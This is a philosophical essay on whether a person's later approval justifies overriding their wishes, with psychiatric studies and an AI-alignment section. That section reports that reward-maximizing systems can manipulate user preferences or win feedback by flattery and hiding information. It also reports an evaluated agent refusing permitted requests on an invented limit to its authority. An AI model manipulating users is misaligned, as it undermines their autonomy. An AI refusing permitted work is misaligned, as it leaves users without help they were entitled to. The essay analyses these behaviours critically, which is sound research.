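One objection is that an agent could brainwash someone into approving. Chwang replies that brainwashing also invalidates consent given in advance, because it bypasses the person's capacity to reason. He admits that ordinary upbringing also instils the values by which children later judge their parents, and he leaves others to work out which causes of consent are legitimate.

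The hardest objection concerns sex. Chwang imagines a Don Juan who ignores women's refusals because he has good reason to believe they will change their attitude afterwards. Chwang first suggests that readers may be picturing later gratitude, and that if a woman genuinely didn't mind afterwards, Don Juan was "arguably" permitted to proceed. Few people will accept that, and Chwang doesn't rely on it. He then grants that Don Juan commits rape, on the grounds that sex needs special rules under which a refusal typically outweighs consent given at another time. The same rules explain why a woman's refusal now must be respected even if she agreed yesterday.

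But Dougherty's example of Alfred's earring suggests that a present refusal has this force well beyond sex. If Dougherty's general rule is right, later consent could matter only where the person hasn't refused, as when doctors do research in an emergency and have no time to ask. Chwang has this use in mind, among others. Later consent wouldn't help Tom, who had an agreement that ruled out electricity and never asked Mara to change it.

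### Gladness as evidence

Tom's more modest claim was that Mara's gladness is a sign that he chose well. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) examines when such a sign is reliable. Harman was deciding one night whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. She thinks this was good reasoning, though not conclusive. Working was the better choice, which explained both why she should do it and why she would be glad afterwards. Her future gladness was evidence that the choice was right, but did not make it right.

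She compares this with parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that would let him understand speech and learn to speak. The parents have deaf friends who value the lives they have led and don't wish their deafness could have been treated. The parents foresee that without the implant, deafness will shape their son's character, interests and friendships. They will love the man he becomes and be glad they left his deafness untreated. Harman thinks this gladness would be entirely reasonable, but that the parents would be wrong to conclude from it that they should refuse the implant.

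The reasoning about the paper and the implant seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and won't be worse placed to judge it then. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because the truth about a past event doesn't change, so a person can treat her better-informed future self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer does change, partly because people come to love others. When their son is twenty, the parents have a reason to be glad that he is who he is. They can't rely on that reason while he is a baby, because that man doesn't exist yet and may never exist.

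Harman's example relies on her view that deafness limits a person's life in important ways and that access to deaf culture, though valuable, doesn't make up for this. Many deaf advocates reject that view, and some see attempts to cure deafness as devaluing them as people. Harman acknowledges that her claim about what the parents should prefer is controversial, but only part of her argument needs it. She can refute the principle as long as the parents aren't required to prefer leaving the baby's deafness untreated. She needs the controversial claim to show that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about.

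Harman's other main example, which makes no assumption about deafness, is a fourteen-year-old girl who knows that if she has a child now, she will love it and be glad she had it. She also knows that if she waits until her twenties, she will love a different child and be glad she waited. Since she will be glad either way, she can't use her future gladness to decide. Harman denies that this makes both choices reasonable, because the girl can already see that her life will go much better if she waits.

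How strongly someone later approves of a decision is no better a guide to whether it was right. In another of Harman's examples, a mother of four is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of it not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will only feel mildly satisfied that she was prudent. She would therefore approve more strongly of having the child, even though it was the worse choice.

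Harman gives a partial list of facts that defeat the inference from later gladness to a good choice. Each could apply to Mara's 9.

| What defeats the inference | How it might apply to Mara |
|---|---|
| The gladness is unreasonable | She is taking a drug that makes her delighted with everything, including the scorch marks round the sockets |
| It results from misleading evidence | An inspector has wrongly told her that the wiring is safe |
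| It arises from love for someone | A lost walker saw the lit window and knocked, and she married him |
| It arises from an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been | She now writes there every night and can't see herself in the woman who went to bed at dusk |

If Mara doesn't know about the inspector's mistake, Harman would say she is reasoning well and has been unlucky. If she knows she is glad only because of the walker, she should stop treating her gladness as evidence about the wiring.

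The philosopher R. Jay Wallace has written about affirming a past event because one's present attachments depend on it. Mara might affirm the wiring in this way, since without it she would never have met her husband. But she can still think that Tom had no right to do it. Her attachment to her husband explains why she wouldn't undo Tom's decision, but Tom couldn't have considered that attachment when he made it.

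Suppose nothing on Harman's list applies, and Mara is glad simply because her evenings are warmer and she can read without straining her eyes. Her 9 is then reasonable evidence that the wiring was good for her, but not good evidence that Tom should have done it. In the case of the paper, what Harman should do and what would be best were the same thing. But Tom had made a promise, and how well the lights work doesn't affect whether he was free to break it. The philosopher Dana Howard has raised further doubts about using this kind of reasoning to decide for someone else.

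### Does regret show that the agent did wrong?

In the original story, Tom keeps the cabin plain and Mara wishes he hadn't. If gladness is fallible evidence of a good choice, her regret should be fallible evidence of a bad one. Harman asks whether regret can mislead in the same way as gladness. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of a choice that wasn't best, so perhaps an aversion could make it reasonable to regret a choice that was best. She considers torture, which is so horrible that a victim might reasonably wish to have avoided it at any cost. But Harman doubts that a mother could reasonably regret having endured torture to save her child if there was no other way. She leaves open whether an aversion ever makes it reasonable to regret the best choice.

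Harman asks about reasonable regret on balance, where a person wishes, all things considered, that she had acted differently. A person can also regret what she lost by making a choice and still be glad she made it. A low score could reflect either kind of regret.

John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge helps separate regret from wrongdoing. Someone is about to step onto the bridge, there is no time to warn him, and a passer-by pulls him back. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by acts rightly, and Chwang thinks the man's likely consent afterwards explains why. Suppose the man then hears about the danger and is furious because he wanted to take the risk. If consent is necessary, as Carter argued, and no fact or correction would change his mind, the rescue was unjustified.

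The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* takes the opposite view. The man's anger makes it wrong to stop him a second time, but the original rescue was justified as long as nobody knew he would object. This is more plausible, because the passer-by had a few seconds to act and no way to ask. It also fits Mara's 4, which doesn't make Tom wrong to have followed her instructions. Tom's case is stronger than the passer-by's, since he had asked Mara and she had told him.

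### What psychiatric patients say afterwards

Psychiatric admissions provide a real-world test of something like Dworkin's wager. According to *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, a 1999 study by Gardner and colleagues, one influential argument for involuntary admission is that people who refuse hospital will probably decide after treatment that they needed it. The researchers interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission and re-interviewed 267 of them (62%) four to eight weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) had changed their minds.

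A doctor who relied on later consent in Chwang's way would need a reasonable expectation of getting it, and 52% is barely more than half. That figure is also uncertain, because 166 patients weren't re-interviewed. And patients who think they don't need hospital aren't necessarily the ones doctors detain.

Priebe and colleagues studied 1,570 involuntary patients in *Patients’ views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation* (2009). They interviewed half of them in the first week and re-interviewed 51% of that group, about 400 people, a year later. Of these, 40% considered their original admission justified. The researchers counted only ratings above the neutral midpoint as approval, so the other 60% includes people who had no firm view.

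The patients who dropped out could change this result a lot. About 785 people gave a first interview, and about 160 of them are known to have approved a year later. The true approval rate among the 785 could be anywhere from 20%, if everyone who dropped out disapproved, to 69%, if they all approved. The patients who approved had also tended to be more satisfied with their treatment in the first week, so some may have had a fairly good opinion of the hospital from the start.

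Studies with shorter follow-ups have kept more of their patients. In a study of 11 European countries published in 2010, Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission and 1,613 (69%) three months later. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries. Researchers reached 1,353 patients at three months, about two-thirds of the sample, and 847 of them (62.6%) approved of their admission. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had medicated by force (57.7%) than among the rest (64.6%). About one in nine patients were still in hospital when they answered, which may have made some of them reluctant to criticise it.

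Together, the studies suggest that later approval is common but far from universal. The gap between 63% at three months and 40% at one year doesn't show that approval fades, because the studies covered different patients in different places.

Patients' answers also depend on what they are asked. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a South African study, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased that they had been admitted. Patients with better insight into their illness were more likely to be pleased. However, the questionnaire that measured insight also asked whether patients thought they had needed to be in hospital, which weakens this finding as support for the hospitals.

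Christina Katsakou and colleagues found a similar division in interviews. Some patients believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had kept them from further harm, but still thought a shorter voluntary stay or less coercive care at home might have been enough. Others thought the admission was wrong and experienced it as an unjust attack on their independence. A yes-or-no question about whether the admission was right would hide the first group's doubts.

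Later approval carries some weight in these cases. If acute illness clouded a patient's judgment and treatment restored it, she is better placed to judge her admission a year later than she was on the day. Even then, she may know only that she got better. To decide whether the admission was justified, an assessor would also need to know how dangerous her condition looked at the time, what else the doctor could have offered and whether the doctor tried it. A doctor who detained people without examining them would have acted wrongly even if they all thanked him later. And a suicidal man's lasting anger wouldn't show that his doctor was wrong to detain him if the doctor had examined him carefully and found no gentler way to keep him alive.

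## What if the agent's decision caused the change in preferences?

So far, Mara's tastes have changed for reasons unrelated to Tom. Suppose instead that she would keep loving lamplight as long as the cabin stayed plain, and that only living with electric light would make her prefer it. This would be an induced preference change, meaning one caused by the agent or the option he chose.

| What Tom does | Mara's final score for a plain cabin | Mara's final score for a modernised cabin |
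|---|---|---|
| Keeps it plain | 8 | 3 |
| Wires it | 4 | 9 |

Mara will approve whatever Tom does. If he cares only about the highest final rating, he should wire the cabin, since that would earn a 9 instead of an 8, even though it would break the agreement. An assessor will learn almost nothing from a high rating about whether he kept his word.

### Approval that the treatment produces

The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone who overrides a person's wishes for her own good must be able to argue that she will accept the decision once she develops or recovers her powers of reason. But he denied that later acceptance was enough. He imagined two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view, which they would then sincerely accept. Rawls held that nobody may put them through this against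 their will, because their reason hasn't failed and doing so would disregard their settled aims.

After the swap, each person would approve of beliefs opposite to the other's, so their approval can't show that either has improved.

*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) presents the case as a conversation with a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy to change her philosophical beliefs. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because she will be glad of it. When asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that he will have given her the treatment. His answer explains what will cause her approval but doesn't justify the treatment.

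Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls rejected this kind of reasoning too quickly. Everyone's values have causes they didn't choose, such as parents and schools. A child who hates piano lessons may, because of them, become an adult who loves playing, and she can explain what is good about music without mentioning that her parents made her practise. Howard thinks it matters whether the treatment simply implanted the approval or led the person to values she can defend independently. If Mara says she can now read on winter evenings and have her elderly mother to stay, she is giving independent reasons for her approval.

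Even if the beneficiary likes the result for good reasons, that may not amount to what Howard calls endorsement. In her example, a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think the father shouldn't have risked it.

Howard's most disturbing case is a supposedly true story, told by the journalist A. J. Liebling, about an old clown from the Fratellini family. When the clown was a child, his father broke his legs so that he would walk comically. In old age, the clown blessed his father for it on television and regretted that people now disapproved of such things. The father could have predicted this gratitude, perhaps from his own experience, but it is hard to believe that this would have justified what he did.

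Harman would say that the father should discount his son's gladness if it comes from the son's inability to identify with the man he would otherwise have been. Howard objects more broadly that predicted gladness never justifies a decision by itself, even when the decision changes nobody's character. Someone choosing between working on a paper and seeing an old friend may expect to be glad either way, so she can learn from her future attitudes only by asking how she would feel after each choice.

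### Adaptive preferences

The clown's gratitude may also reflect an adaptive preference, meaning that he came to want only what was still available to him. The best-known account is Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Denying the fox the grapes doesn't frustrate any desire he still has, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

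LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster had in mind an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Buddhist might. Elster would be suspicious of Mara's love of lamplight if she had first wanted electricity, found that she couldn't afford it and then discovered that she had never cared for it. He would have less reason to be suspicious if she could have had electricity all along and had taught herself to live simply.

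Elster used such cases to argue against the utilitarian view that we should satisfy people's desires. If people's wants adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever we did, so the instruction to satisfy them would not help us choose. It barely helps in Mara's case, since she will like either cabin.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and that a list of central human capabilities should guide basic political principles. Many people over the centuries have preferred to deny women some of the things on that list. According to Howard, Nussbaum counts a preference as adaptive only if a person with restricted options comes to prefer something worse. Elster's test instead depends on how the preference formed, so it can apply even when people don't agree on which option is better.

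That is why Howard uses Elster's version for the clown. The father thinks clowning is the best profession, so he won't accept an argument based on the premise that a comic walk is inferior. But he must accept that breaking his son's legs closes off other careers, because he wants to commit the boy to clowning. The son may then talk himself into being glad as a way of coping. The father can't tell in advance whether his son's gladness would be coping or a free endorsement of clowning, so he can't use the predicted gladness as his justification.

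Outsiders may be too quick to call a preference adaptive when they find it hard to understand. Howard cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who has argued against treating disabled people's preferences as adaptive. Howard thinks a hearing mother can reasonably refuse to see her deaf friends' contentment as a coping mechanism. Being deaf makes some goals harder to reach, but often because of how other people treat deafness. According to one historical account, deafness was not a disability on the island of Martha's Vineyard from the seventeenth century to the early twentieth.

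Howard admits she is simplifying, and her argument depends heavily on the distinction between making a goal harder to reach and taking it away. A hearing child and a deaf child may both be able to become lawyers, but if the deaf child needs an interpreter and nobody will pay for one, the distinction won't help him much. Howard would reply that the fault lies with whoever won't pay, and that the mother shouldn't treat an unjust arrangement as a permanent fact about deafness.

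There are two more reasons to be cautious about the label. First, adjusting to what is possible is often sensible. A man of forty who stops wanting to be a professional footballer and takes up coaching has adapted to his options, but few people would call his love of coaching defective. Second, people who put up with poor conditions may not prefer them. A woman may stay in a badly paid job simply because she has found nothing better. In that case she would leave if she could, so she has no preference for the job that needs explaining away.

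Suspicion of this kind is a better reason to ask more questions than to throw out a rating. If Mara gives a plain cabin an 8 after five years without electricity, an assessor could ask whether she would still want it plain if someone offered to wire it for free. Her 9 for a wired cabin raises less of this suspicion, because wiring lets her use electricity without requiring her to.

### Howard's test

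Howard proposes comparing the attitudes that each option would produce. A decision passes her test if the agent can reasonably predict that the beneficiary will be glad of it, and can reasonably conjecture that the beneficiary would have regretted the alternative. The gladness and the regret must also be reasonable. Regret here means preferring that things had gone the other way.

The test is whether Mara prefers what she has to what she might have had, regardless of how glad she would be. This rules out the argument that Tom should wire the cabin because Mara would score that outcome 9 and the alternative 8. Howard thinks it would be a mistake to compare the two scores, since Mara would have different values in each case.

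Mara's numbers can produce four patterns, depending on how her tastes respond to Tom's choice.

| How Mara's tastes respond | If Tom keeps it plain | If Tom wires it | Result of Howard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay as they were | Glad (8 against 3) | Regret (3 against 8) | Supports keeping it plain |
| They change whatever he does | Regret (4 against 9) | Glad (9 against 4) | Supports wiring it |
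| They change only if he wires it | Glad (8 against 3) | Glad (9 against 4) | Inconclusive |
| They turn against whatever she gets | Regret (4 against 9) | Regret (3 against 8) | Inconclusive |

If Mara comes to dislike whatever she gets, she resembles Milo, the boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is there and to be there when he is not. Howard doesn't think this makes Milo irrational, since both of his options may just be bad.

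If her preferences change only when Tom wires the cabin, she resembles Stevie, the deaf baby in Howard's version of Harman's example. Stevie's mother expects him to be reasonably glad whether or not he gets a cochlear implant. Howard thinks she can still go wrong. Some deaf advocates accept that Stevie would be glad either way and still think that implanting the device so early would do him a disservice. Since his expected gladness doesn't favor either choice, his mother has to decide on other grounds.

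Strictly, the test doesn't settle the case of the clown's father either. His son will be glad if the father leaves his legs alone, and probably also if the father breaks them. Howard reaches her verdict by asking which gladness the father can trust. An unharmed son's gladness would be reasonable, while an injured son's might be a way of coping, so the father is justified in leaving him alone. In Mara's case, neither gladness looks suspicious enough to decide the case this way.

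Tom has other grounds for deciding, because he promised to keep the cabin plain. The promise matters even if he can foresee that Mara's tastes will change whatever he does. Wiring the cabin would then pass Howard's test, but Howard writes about parents and young children partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide. Mara is a competent adult who kept that authority for herself.

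If Tom had permission to make whatever improvements he thought best, the inconclusive result would matter more. He would have to consider the cost of the wiring and how long Mara would dislike it before her tastes changed. He could also ask her whether she wants to become someone who likes electric light. She would answer from her current preferences, because she wouldn't have the later ones yet.

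### A reward function that can change

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, face the same problem in mathematical form. Many describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step, and the system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. The reward function represents what the person wants and stays the same throughout.

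Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single function with a family of them. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" that the person can be in, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state together:

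T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The action a appears in this expression, so what the system does can affect what the person will want. Tom's options fit this model. One θ assigns 8 to a plain cabin and 3 to a modernised one, while another assigns 4 to the plain cabin and 9 to the modernised one. Wiring the cabin moves Mara from the first θ to the second.

Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths her reward function might take over time, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Mara's case is ambiguous because one of her possible selves wants a plain cabin and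 the other wants a wired one.

A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects a person's evaluation, because current methods for learning what people want don't separate these. In this model, a salesman who lies to someone about a television and a teacher who teaches someone to love opera have both changed that person's reward function.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this now, so he scores the first showing at −100. Once converted, he scores each further showing at 100. A system that adds up the scores he gives at the time is down 100 points after the first step, even after the second and ahead from the third on, so it converts him.

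### Which reward function should the system maximise?

Most of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare add up the scores

R_θ(s, a, s′)

over all the steps, but they differ in which θ they use. To see how they work, suppose that wiring the cabin at the start would change Mara's tastes after one year, and that they would otherwise stay the same. The totals below cover five years.

| Objective | Tastes that score each year | Plain | Wired | What Tom should do |
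|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that year | 40 | 39 | Keep it plain |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 40 | 45 | Wire it |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | 40 | 15 | Keep it plain |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without his influence | 40 | 15 | Keep it plain |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that year, with any influence forbidden | 40 | Forbidden | Keep it plain |
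| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one year ahead | 8 | 3 | Keep it plain |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | 40 or 20 | 15 or 45 | Depends on the set chosen |
| ParetoUD | Every set, each compared with doing nothing | Allowed | Fails by her first tastes | Keep it plain |

Real-time reward looked like the most plausible yearly standard when Mara's tastes changed by themselves, but it is less attractive when Tom can change them. Over n years the plain cabin is worth 8n and the wired one 3 + 9(n − 1), so they tie at six years. Over seven years or more the wired cabin is worth more, so by this standard Tom should wire it and wait for Mara to like it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In a simple class of cases with two reward functions, if the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without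 it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to influence her. They argue that recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, pursue something close to real-time reward when developers train them to maximise clicks over time.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably help. A myopic system has no incentive to work toward converting Bob, but it may still show people clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and disappoints people only later. Clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

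Final reward is based on the sensible idea that people judge better in retrospect. But it gives no weight to what anyone wanted before the influence, so a system that maximises it would convert Bob even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback resembles this objective, because people compare a model's answers after reading them. A model can win these comparisons by flattering people or hiding information from them.

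Relying on the person's initial preferences can trap her in them, even though it looks safer. If a therapy chatbot learns at the outset that a client approves of his unhealthy thought patterns, it may keep encouraging them after he would otherwise have begun to question them. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would work to keep him one, and would pull him back if he changed his mind. Asking him again every year might not help, because if the system has kept him in his old views, he will repeat them.

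Judging outcomes by a person's initial tastes can even lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to take up poetry and then keep him writing it, even though he now scores every step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same problem, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the system. The constrained version avoids this by forbidding any influence, but in most of the paper's examples that leaves the system with nothing to do. Privileged reward depends on the judgment of whoever chooses the correct tastes, and it can also push someone away from those tastes, as it does with Derek.

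ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could have. From the policies that meet this requirement, the system chooses one that it can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another. Under this rule, Tom could mend the roof, because Mara wants to stay dry whatever she thinks of electricity, but he couldn't wire the cabin.

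Under six of the eight objectives, Tom should keep the cabin plain, but this result comes from the numbers, and the same numbers can describe a very different case. Suppose a heavy drinker scores a life of drinking 8 and a sober life 3, but after a year without alcohol would score them 4 and 9. Most people would want a helper to get him through that year, yet over five years, the helper should leave him alone under the same six objectives. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's example, which seems quite different when the story is changed. They think the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right answer, and that somebody has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate.

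The model also leaves out promises. An agent who keeps an agreement isn't maximising initial reward, though he may look as though he is. Mara can release Tom from their agreement with a phone call in year three, whereas a system tied to her initial preferences would have to ignore the call. But Tom can rely on her release less the more he did to bring it about, for example by spending two years leaving brochures for solar panels on her kitchen table.

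Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are simple, and that it can be hard to define what counts as doing nothing for a real system. They assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing an objective is hard even with perfect knowledge. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem either.

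### Limits on influence

Later work has focused less on which preferences to maximise and more on how much a system may change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences would develop under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. B caps the total divergence over the whole period, and δ_max caps the shift in any single step.

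Applying this requires measuring the distance between two sets of preferences. If they are probabilities of choosing various options, *Constructive Alignment* suggests standard measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability has to move to turn one set into the other. If Mara would choose lamplight on 90% of evenings with a plain cabin, but on 20% after living with electricity, the distance is 0.7. If the 90% would have fallen to 30% even without electricity, Tom's wiring accounts for a distance of only 0.1. Judging Tom's influence therefore depends heavily on a forecast of what Mara would have preferred without it, which nobody can observe.

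A limit of this kind would stop a system from quickly making large changes to someone's preferences, which is useful when nobody can agree on which changes are good. But a distance measures only the size of a change, so the drinker's recovery would count against the limit as much as an equally large change for the worse, and a small push towards something harmful might stay within it.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a related problem for whole populations. It argues that personalised assistants treat the current preferences they infer as a fixed target, and so don't allow for changes in the user or in society. It analyses how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social networks and differences between people. An assistant that serves each person's present tastes very faithfully might therefore be a poor guide when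 those tastes need to change.

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues and the study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues both support the worry that a system can earn approval by influencing the person who gives it. But the shopping chatbot misled people about televisions without changing what they wanted from one, and the Claude study covered only single conversations, so it couldn't show whether anyone's preferences had changed permanently. To find that out, researchers would have to record what people wanted before they used the system, follow them for months and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it.

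## How can an agreement be written and checked so that changing preferences do not settle the verdict?

By the end of year five, Mara and Tom have little to judge the work by except a promise, a cabin and a score of 4. At the signing, when neither knew how things would turn out, they could have written down what would count as good work, agreed what to do if Mara changed her mind, and named someone to settle disputes. They could then have kept records along the way.

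### Criteria recorded at the outset

Written criteria protect Tom if Mara later adopts a different standard, and Mara if Tom forgets, or claims to forget, what they agreed. But the list can be unclear or incomplete. "Without electricity" clearly rules out wiring, but Mara may never have thought about a battery-powered smoke alarm. People also tend to list what is easy to check. Tom could do everything on Mara's list and still let brambles cover the path to the lake because neither of them had thought to mention it.

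*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that shop and do business for people. A contract requires the agent to act on requests, be loyal, take care, stay within its authority and disclose conflicts of interest. The agent must also let the user confirm or correct a purchase, a rule taken from a US model law on electronic transactions. A separate file lists what the user has authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved shops.

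The agent then responds to 47 invented scenarios. Seven programs check its replies against fixed rules, and a language model compares each reply with a prewritten description of what a faithful agent would do. Nobody asks a user how satisfied she is, so a change in her tastes can't affect the marks.

Greenwood tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent. The judging model passed all 7 of the agent's replies in the business scenarios and 33 of 40 in the consumer ones. In each of the seven failures, the agent refused a request it should have handled. For example, when a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that valuations were outside its authority, although the limits in its file applied only to purchases. Tom would be making a similar mistake if Mara asked what a new stove would cost and he answered that she had hired him only to maintain the cabin.

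The agent still passed the confirmation rule when it refused to value the car, because there was no purchase to confirm. Its perfect record on that rule, 47 out of 47, is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. Greenwood had already corrected a similar problem with the rule on conflicts of interest. An earlier version of the test gave the agent a pass even when a scenario contained no sign of a conflict. The revised version marks such cases "not applicable", which leaves only three scenarios that tested the rule. A check on Tom should likewise mark storm repairs "not applicable" if no storm hit the cabin in five years, since nobody knows whether he would have made them.

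Even detailed criteria need interpreting. In one scenario, a user wants a credit report on John Doe to give to a bank. The agent refused on privacy grounds and failed the test, because the expected answer was to produce the report with care. Greenwood admits that this refusal looks more defensible than the others, and many people would side with the agent. The test also doesn't cover whether an agent stays loyal over many exchanges, which is what Mara most needs to know about a caretaker.

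### A rule for later changes of mind

Written criteria record what Mara wanted at the signing, but not what Tom should do if she wants something else in year three. The strictest rule would be to ignore her later wishes. Psychiatrists have some experience with rules like this through self-binding directives, also known as Ulysses contracts. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) defines these as documents in which people consent in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment under conditions they specify.

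These directives are for people whose capacity to decide about treatment comes and goes, as it can in bipolar disorder. Suppose a woman knows that during manic episodes she spends her savings and refuses all help. While well, she may want to instruct her doctors to treat her in the next episode before the money is gone, whatever she says then.

The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a Dutch interview study by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023). According to Scholten and colleagues, the person writing the directive must be at least 16, and an independent physician must confirm that she has capacity when she writes it. The directive must describe when treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. But getting legal authorisation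 to act on a directive can take more than four weeks, and by then the savings may be gone. German law doesn't let people order their own involuntary treatment in this way. In England and Wales, professionals can consider an advance request when they decide on an admission, but the decision remains theirs.

Many patients support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) used a 2017 online survey that a British charity sent to its mailing list. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% said others should respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness, and 10% were against. The paper also analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Support in this group was 82%, partly because undecided people were less likely to explain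 their answers. Of these supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Experience of detention didn't seem to put people off, since 36% of supporters had been detained, compared with 25% of opponents.

These figures probably overstate support among patients in general. Fewer than 6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed the survey, and the question began with the claim that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records what people think while well, which is when they would make the binding statement.

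Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 argued that their thinking when unwell could be valid. One described being happy and productive when manic, and making progress in life that would be impossible in hospital. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Practical worries were more common, and some supporters shared them. For example, a person might change her mind while well and forget to update the document.

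An expiry date would largely solve the problem of forgotten updates. The defence of mania is harder to answer, because if it is right, the well self has no better claim to speak for the person. The usual reply is that a directive should apply only once the person has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. This is close to Dougherty's view that a present refusal counts only if it is well-formed. But doctors can often do the most good at the first warning signs, when the patient may still have capacity. Acting then risks overriding a competent refusal, while waiting for a clear loss of capacity may leave it too late to prevent the harm she feared. Some theorists would let doctors follow a directive whether or not the patient has capacity. Gergel and colleagues call this the most controversial model, and most of their respondents seemed to assume that capacity had to be impaired first.

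Scholten and colleagues compared studies of patients, families and professionals in the three countries. One of the German studies, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022), drew on 17 interviews and a focus group of five researchers. Most participants across the three countries favoured the directives. They worried about outdated documents, pressure from relatives and the difficulty of assessing capacity, but rarely about whether the past and present selves are the same person.

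This is evidence that people find the directives acceptable, but it doesn't show that the directives work. Scholten and colleagues also cite research showing that psychiatric advance directives reduce involuntary admissions, but that broader category includes documents that don't ask anyone to override a refusal.

Mara has no good reason to write a directive of this kind, because she is competent throughout and her liking for light switches isn't a symptom of illness. But she could use a milder rule that delays some of her requests without overriding them. Tom would stop a job as soon as she told him to, but if she asked for something she had ruled out, such as wiring, he would wait a month and then ask her to confirm it. This would protect her from a passing enthusiasm after a weekend at a friend's lodge. It wouldn't address a change of mind that she never mentioned, or show whether Tom's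 brochures had given her the idea.

### Logs, repeated ratings and outside judges

To judge Tom's decisions by what he knew at the time, an assessor has to find out what he knew. Tom can help by logging each important decision, along with what he had learned, the options he considered and his reasons. Because he writes the log himself, he could leave out embarrassing facts or make up better reasons later. This would be harder if he had to send Mara each entry the same day, with a photograph or the surveyor's report attached. Even if he is honest, he won't record a leak he never looked for. Keeping a log may also tempt him to choose whatever is easiest to justify on paper.

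Ratings at several dates can show when Mara's opinion changed, and they are more useful if she scores both the cabin as it is and an imagined modernised one. If only the real cabin's score falls, the cabin itself may have a problem, such as a roof that needs repair. If the two scores swap order, Mara's tastes, beliefs or circumstances have probably changed, but neither the scores nor the then-test can show which. If Tom knows that Mara rates the cabin in August, he can also tidy it in July to raise its score. The more often she rates it, the more likely it is that ordinary inconsistency will look like a change of mind.

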